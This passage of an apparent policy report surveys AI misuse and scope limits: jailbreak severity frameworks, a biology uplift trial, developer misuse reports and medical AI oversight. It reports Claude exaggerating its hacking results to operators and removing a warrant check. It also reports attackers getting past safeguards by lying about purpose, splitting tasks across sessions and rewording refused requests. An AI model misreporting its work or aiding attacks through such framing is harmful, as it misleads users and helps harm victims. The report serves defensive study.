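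*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and judge how serious it is. Three of CNAS's four proposed axes resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. This is a useful addition, because the UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to get single answers from Fable 5 than a complete attack. Unlike AI companies, government assessors would have no product to sell, but after June 2026 few people at Anthropic would assume that they were impartial. Publishing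 the test results would make either kind of assessor easier to trust.

The choice of baseline causes another difficulty. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "existing widely available tools", including weaker models, but it is unclear whether that means weaker models as sold or after being jailbroken. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. If a jailbroken Gemini counts, one company's poor safeguards lower the score of every jailbreak of its rivals' models. This reflects the choices an attacker has, but it would also let every developer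 call jailbreaks of its own models harmless because other developers' models can be jailbroken too.

A correct score of zero means that a jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker can already do, but the attack can still cause harm. Some computers still run software with the Log4Shell flaw, for example, and an attacker who uses AI to find them can do real damage. Unlike a jailbreak's score, the basic score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when another flaw gives attackers the same access. A jailbreak's score can fall when a competitor releases a stronger model, even if nobody has repaired anything, so developers would need to rescore old jailbreaks regularly. A low score would also be a poor reason to stop watching for the attack.

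In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the industry seems to be settling on capability gain as a central measure for jailbreaks.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

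In cybersecurity, an assessor can give several models the same code and compare the results within hours. The equivalent test in biology is whether people with AI help can do laboratory work that similar people without it can't. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either leading AI models or ordinary internet resources. The participants attempted tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus from genetic material.

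Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices do the whole job. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

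So few people finished the complete set of tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

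The trial did not test jailbreaks, but it helps estimate how much they could add. A jailbroken model is seldom more useful than the same model answering freely, and is often less useful. To the extent that the models in the trial answered participants' questions, jailbroken versions would have helped novices no more than those models did. The trial doesn't establish such a limit for later models such as Fable 5, whose help with biology Anthropic considered dangerous enough to block. A model that is better at diagnosing failed experiments might help people who got stuck in 2025, and people also get better at using AI with practice.

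Written tests are a poor guide to practical help, and this is the finding most likely to hold for newer models. The models of 2025 already did well on biology questions, but their users still mostly failed at laboratory work, where success depends partly on manual skill and on noticing that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 therefore justify caution, but they don't establish how much a novice could do with it in a laboratory. The trial also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do, since trained biologists already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Testing either would take another trial, and trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after it ended, and Anthropic released Fable 5 four months after that.

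## What malicious users have done with deployed AI

Jailbreak tests and laboratory trials estimate what attackers could do with AI. Evidence of actual misuse comes mainly from journalists, developers who ban hostile customers, and government agencies that deal with victims. None of them set out to count jailbreaks, so their records provide only indirect evidence of how often malicious users needed one.

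### Misuse in the news, 2023 to early 2024

For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind and its sister company Jigsaw, used software that scans millions of online sources for signs of abuse, then searched news sites and blogs by keyword. They counted only deliberate misuse, so they would have excluded a lawyer who trusted citations invented by an AI.

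"Generative AI Misuse: A Taxonomy of Tactics and Insights from Real-World Data" (2024) sorts the tactics in reported cases of misuse into two groups. In the first, people use a system's ordinary abilities, for example to clone a politician's voice or write profiles for hundreds of fake accounts. In the second, they compromise the system itself by jailbreaking it, injecting prompts or corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases involved only the first kind. The most common goals were to sway public opinion (27%), to make money from products such as mass-produced books or fake nude images (21%), and to defraud people (18%). In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of several colleagues.

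The data include four instances of jailbreaking, all by researchers. Of the 30 recorded uses of tactics that target an AI system itself, 28 were research demonstrations. The other two were a tool that lets artists spoil their images for any model trained on them without permission, and a chatbot that someone altered to produce uncensored content.

This is weak evidence that criminals seldom jailbroke models. A journalist who finds a fake video doesn't see the prompts behind it, so the case would count as ordinary use even if someone had tricked the generator into making it. Marchal and colleagues also define jailbreaking as removing a model's restrictions completely, which excludes tricks that work for only one request, and they acknowledge that attacks on models may go unreported. Their finding that most cases took little technical skill is better supported, because anyone can operate a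 voice-cloning tool. Some uses didn't break the tools' terms of service. For example, political campaigns published flattering AI-generated images of their candidates without saying so.

### What developers found among their own users

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, and 65% to make files or code harder to detect. Only 6.5% had used it for "lateral movement", or getting from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

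The risk from malicious accounts may be rising. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They note that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably overrepresents frequent users.

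A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Marchal and colleagues had found that fakes and scams took little skill, and the same now seems to be true of much hacking. But the catalogue classifies what attackers do to their victims, not how they get a model to help. Individual cases are therefore more informative about jailbreaks than these figures, which don't show how many of the 832 needed one.

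**Espionage.** Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks and ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at once. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

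Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators got Claude to help by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

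The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. Claude had often exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Their hacking tools were mostly standard open-source programs. Claude mainly saved the group labour, since it could do in parallel what would otherwise have taken a team.

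**Weapons.** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. It had one copy of the model write code, another do research and a third review the code. The group already had the hardware and the expertise to work with it, and it carried out the test launch itself. It concealed the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

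The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned its accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

**Propaganda.** A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran a daily propaganda operation through a local radio station. The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and staff contracts. Claude also wrote criteria for rating the station's staff. When Claude pointed out that the criteria gave weight to politics, the user relabelled them in neutral terms, scored the staff's articles against them and asked Claude which staff to keep or dismiss. People still had to arrange distribution, partly by providing places on a Russian media training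 course in return for airtime on the national broadcaster.

The user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic learned of the operation from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks Russian influence in Africa. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently missed the account, whose output looked like ordinary journalism.

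### How much depended on a jailbreak

Anthropic's 2026 account describes two more cases. In one, a user linked to the Chinese security services wanted a report on people who might petition or protest. In the other, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and had Claude remove a check for a warrant.

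| Operation | How the user dealt with the safeguards | Did it need a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage | Lied about identity and purpose | Yes |
| Yemeni weapons group | Hid the purpose and split up the work | Probably, for some requests |
| Radio propaganda | Asked for ordinary writing and office work, and reworded what Claude refused | Mostly not |
| Chinese report on petitioners | Asked again after a refusal, and got guidance naming ten private citizens | Yes, but a very simple one |
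| Malian phone surveillance | Asked for software engineering | Anthropic describes none |

None of these users seems to have needed techniques as elaborate as those researchers develop. Where a jailbreak was necessary, a false story or a second attempt was enough. This may be because the users were using Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have lighter safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with strong safeguards deterring attackers, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and anyone it refused could turn to another model.

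Splitting a job into innocent-looking parts is hard to classify as a jailbreak, because each part may be something the safeguards should allow. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user who was building malware and phishing pages, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this difficulty when they argued that a model can't refuse correctly if the user withholds the facts that would reveal an attack. In the Iranian case, though, Anthropic held some of those facts in other conversations. A safeguard that compared conversations could have used them, although the user had spread the work over 16 free organisational accounts, which makes comparison harder.

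Some malicious users didn't need a jailbreak because the safeguards never engaged. Claude refused when two Iranian units linked to the security services asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it gave them much of the surveillance software they wanted. In another Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

Scammers seem to need jailbreaks less than other malicious users do, because a model has no reason to refuse a request to correct or translate a message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use ChatGPT to run its existing scams faster and with fewer errors.

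### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers can also avoid a developer's controls by using someone else's account. Programs connect to a commercial model with an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Criminals also sell stolen keys through unofficial resellers, so banning an account may cut off the victim of the theft while the attacker switches to another key.

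This trade is part of the official explanation for a recent increase in attacks. On November 24, 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs that direct a model through an attack, and were built for authorised security tests.

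The NCSC found no new kind of weakness behind the attacks. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they find forgotten passwords and unprotected systems that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They are easy to detect for now because they generate conspicuous traffic. The agency believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This supports the case for putting most defences at the target, since a framework running on an open-weight model has no developer who can stop it.

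The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on December 5, gives a similar warning. It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's required term for AI.) Many of the attackers' methods were familiar, such as trying common passwords on large numbers of accounts. The FBI named Artex, the framework that the NCSC also considers the most prominent, as one example of a wider shift. In *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, Skinner (2026) points out that the FBI did not identify the victims or the attackers, and adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

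The trend is more credible because two governments noticed it, and both noticed the same framework. Its size is uncertain because words like "marked" and "numerous" don't give a rate. At the start of November, the head of the NCSC had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents still to come. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted at the time that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software companies were finding and fixing far more. The later report of a rise since September may reflect the time victims take to discover and report a break-in.

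The role of jailbreaks is also unclear from these warnings. The commercial model's safeguards still apply to someone using a resold key, but someone with an open-weight model can avoid refusals entirely. Neither agency has said what share of the attacks used each.

### What the records miss

Each developer sees only part of an operation. Malicious users combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The people running one influence operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts for videos that they apparently meant to make with other models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but another company would have had to spot the videos.

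Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence, while Guru and colleagues studied only hacking. A reader's idea of what malicious users do would depend heavily on which of these they read. A dramatic case can also be good publicity, since it shows how capable a model is and how closely the company watches for abuse.

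The detected cases are a biased sample even before anyone selects from them. Suppose that a share j of malicious users rely on jailbreaks, and that the developer is k times as likely to catch them as to catch the others. The share of jailbreakers among the users it catches is then

kj / (kj + 1 − j)

Developers' records may well exaggerate the importance of jailbreaks, because repeated refusals attract attention while a fraudster's requests for polite business letters do not. For example, if a fifth of malicious users jailbreak the model and are four times as likely to be caught as the rest, they make up half of the detected cases. The records could also understate the importance of jailbreaks if the most skilled jailbreakers escape notice.

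Open-weight models leave no log with the developer. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but did not shut the system down. In such cases investigators have to rely on evidence from the victims. The FBI tells organisations to look for sudden bursts of traffic, account names created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the text that a program sends to identify itself. These traces can show which framework an attacker used, but not whether the model ever refused a request.

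## Use outside the purpose the software was built for

People who use software outside its intended purpose usually mean no harm. Many don't know that its intended use has limits because they have never opened the document where the developer states them.

### How developers state a scope and how use drifts past it

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card, a short document published with a model. It describes the intended uses and users, lists uses that are out of scope, and reports how well the model works for different groups of people. A model card cannot enforce these limits. OpenAI's card for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, listed every deployed use as out of scope, commercial or not. But OpenAI had published the model's weights, and other developers soon built CLIP into image generators, including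 the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

A usage policy is stronger, because customers accept it as a condition of service and the developer can close their accounts. Regulators' approvals of medical devices are stronger still. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it specified the patients (adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease) and the camera. The manufacturer may not market the software for anyone else. But doctors may generally use an approved device on other patients if they think it appropriate, which is known as off-label use.

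Software can end up being used outside its intended scope in several ways. People may bring a specific need to a general tool, as when someone with chest pain asks the chatbot they normally use for recipes. A purchaser may put a tool it already has to a second use, since this needs no new contract and the tool often isn't tested again. The task may also stay the same while the population changes, for example when a hospital starts admitting older patients. This change is the easiest to miss because nobody has decided to use the software differently.

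### Why a good tool can fail on other people

A developer usually reports two measures of a diagnostic tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. As with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described, the chance that a positive result is right also depends on how common the condition is:

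chance that a positive is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a specialist clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the condition. It correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so a positive result is right 69% of the time. If a general practice uses the tool with the same sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 people, of whom only ten have the condition, it correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so a positive result is right only 8% of the time.

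Sensitivity and specificity can change too. A tool developed on severe cases may miss mild ones, and software may have learned patterns that reflect one hospital's practices more than the disease itself.

Both problems affected software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without sepsis, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Across several outside tests, the AUC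 ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Epic had also tested the model against non-clinical records of who had sepsis. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, so they were unlikely to notice either weakness.

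The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets hospitals adjust it using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score needed | Visits with sepsis | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
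| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but its results still varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The table also shows that prevalence affects the share of alerts that are right. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were right there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same accuracy, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

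Even with this version, Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, which a busy ward could overlook. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients whose sepsis appeared in that period, so the published accuracy doesn't apply to them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Local adjustment and testing clearly help, but adoption is slow. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

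### A prison tool in the courtroom

COMPAS is a questionnaire and scoring system that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, which used it to decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, the scores also began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting, pleaded guilty in 2013 to two lesser charges. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret, so he couldn't challenge how it had produced his scores.

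In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, noting that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. It allowed judges to continue consulting COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the developer designed the tool for corrections, that some studies had found it rated minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

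The court's compromise has some merit. Judges already estimate the risk of reoffending, and a tested score may well be more accurate than their untested guesses. COMPAS also predicts the same outcome in a courtroom as in a parole office. But a corrections officer can respond to a high score by assigning more supervision or a treatment programme, whereas a judge must also decide how much punishment the person deserves for what they did, and even a perfectly accurate prediction wouldn't settle that.

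The warnings may not change much. According to an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017), they were unlikely to make judges properly sceptical, because they omitted the strength of the criticisms and judges had little means of evaluating the tool. A judge who has read a score can't easily prove, even to himself, that it didn't affect the length of a sentence.

Another Wisconsin case shows that a developer's view of what a tool is for can change. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that a judge rejected a plea deal for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, after seeing his COMPAS scores. Prosecutors had recommended a year in jail, but the judge gave him two years in prison. On appeal, the tool's creator, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given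 that originally without COMPAS. But Brennan also testified that he had gradually softened his opposition to its use in court. A scope statement gives weak protection if the developer relaxes it after customers have already gone beyond it.

### Chatbots as medical advisers and counsellors

Health advice is the largest case of people using a general tool for a specific need. In a March 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. In June, KFF found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from about 17% two years earlier.

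Some of these people would otherwise get no advice. Around one in five of those who use AI for health told KFF that the cost of care or difficulty getting it was a major reason for doing so. People also use AI as a counsellor. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week.

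Under OpenAI's terms, users should not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The usage policy it published in October 2025 forbids using its services to provide tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. When some users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The model would still answer such questions, but the policy made users responsible for any reliance on the answers.

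Product launches have made it much harder to call this use unintended. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. Anthropic announced health features for Claude that month. OpenAI says its product supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That distinction may satisfy a regulator, but it is hard for a worried user to follow, because someone who uploads a blood test and asks whether the result is dangerous is asking for something very close to a diagnosis. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such wording would not count if the provider's own marketing promoted the use.

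So the developers' position now depends more on whether chatbots' answers about health help people than on whether people should ask for them. Lawsuits have begun to raise that question in court. In one, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

### Good models, poor results

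The best evidence on whether chatbots help the public with medical decisions comes from a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

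When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

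The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with a participant. When they failed to mention one, it was often because they had too little information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when the model did mention a relevant condition, the participant's reply included one in at most about half of cases.

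Participants were poor at choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

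The usual substitutes for testing with real people, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have revealed the problem. Models that scored over 80% on related medical exam questions sometimes produced results below 20% with users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results in a given scenario also hardly predicted those of real people.

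The study has limits. Participants imagined symptoms from a written description, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, for which a search engine works fairly well. Most importantly, the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger.

How far newer models have closed the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it depends on what has improved. Better medical knowledge alone can't do much for naming conditions, because the models of 2024 already did that correctly in about 95% of cases when given all the facts. It could help more with choosing an action, which the models working alone got wrong over 40% of the time. The larger gains would have to come from models that ask for missing symptoms, as a doctor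 does, and give one clear recommendation. Only another trial with real users can establish whether today's chatbots do this well enough. Trials with doctors have found a similar gap, so medical training doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Disclaimers, refusals and hard limits

The easiest way to enforce a scope is a disclaimer telling the user to consult a doctor. It leaves the answer available, which helps people with no other source of advice, but it relies on the user to judge when the answer isn't good enough, which Bean and colleagues' participants did badly. Disclaimers have also become rare. In 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford found them in 26% of 2022 models' answers to medical questions, but in under 1% of 2025 models' answers.

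A refusal is harder to ignore, but a chatbot that refused all health questions would turn away people who only want to know what a word on a prescription means, as well as those who should be in an emergency department. A model could refuse only requests for diagnosis, but users would soon learn to rephrase them. Refusals would also do the most harm to people who can't afford a doctor, and a flat refusal may itself be dangerous for someone in distress.

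In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, but the law doesn't stop people from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne, which began on October 5, 2026, limits what the software may do. The company Nolla Health may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne. Its software takes a medical history by questionnaire, scans the patient's face from five angles and can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. One of the company's clinicians must prescribe any other medication, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

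Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
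- From then on, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

To move to the next stage, the software must agree with the doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These are reasonable tests for a low-risk treatment, though they can't detect rare harms. If a drug seriously injured one patient in 170, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries among 500 patients. The agreement rate may also overstate how well the software performs if the doctors see its recommendation before forming their own view.

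The design avoids both failures that Bean and colleagues observed. The patient completes a fixed questionnaire and a face scan, so they don't have to guess which facts matter, and receives a single treatment plan, so they don't have to choose among several possible diagnoses. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also prohibits the usual disclaimer, so Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the software's output.

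Such a limit is possible because a prescription has legal effect only if the state recognises it. A chatbot can give advice without anyone's permission, so Utah could not limit ChatGPT in the same way. Utah's earlier pilot suggests that choosing the right scope takes some trial and error. Since December 2025 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The list began with 190 drugs and left out painkillers, injectables and drugs for ADHD, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The state later removed several drugs from the list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The head of Utah's AI office, Zach Boyd, said that the software had otherwise been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

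Renewing a prescription can still be risky, although it looks safer than issuing a new one because a doctor has already chosen the drug. A clinician quoted in the same article pointed out that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months, so the original decision may no longer fit. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied for the state in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Bressman and other critics want the software to meet standards as rigorous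 as those for human doctors, but don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing. Boyd says the state involved members of the medical board in planning the acne pilot.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to expand the programme to patients from the age of 13, and that he sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company may provide only the services in its approved proposal. Any change to that proposal needs the written consent of the company, the AI office and the state's licensing division.

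## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, two doctors check every prescription before the patient gets it. Many other plans for medical AI also rely on clinicians to review the AI's output. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that these plans assume the review will be effective and consistent, which isn't always true. Researchers test this assumption by showing doctors a mix of right and wrong advice and recording how they respond to each.

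### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe how well a person uses advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Both matter, because a doctor who ignored the software would have an over-reliance rate of zero but wouldn't benefit from the software.

Counting every wrong suggestion a doctor agrees with can overstate the software's influence, because the doctor may have made some of those mistakes anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the software's wrong suggestion. Suppose software is wrong about 100 scans and a doctor agrees with it on 40, which a simple count would report as a rate of 40%. If she would have made the same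 mistake on 20 of those 40 without the software, and would have read the other 80 scans correctly, the advice misled her on 20 of those 80 scans, or 25%.

The best designs therefore record the doctor's own answer before the advice appears. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the software's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their own. The researchers calculated reliance only from cases in which following the advice would change the result:

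- When the doctor was wrong and the software was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases. The under-reliance rate was therefore about 36%.
- When the doctor was right and the software was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, an over-reliance rate of about 35%.

These rates determine whether advice helps on average:

change in accuracy = A × (1 − U) − B × O

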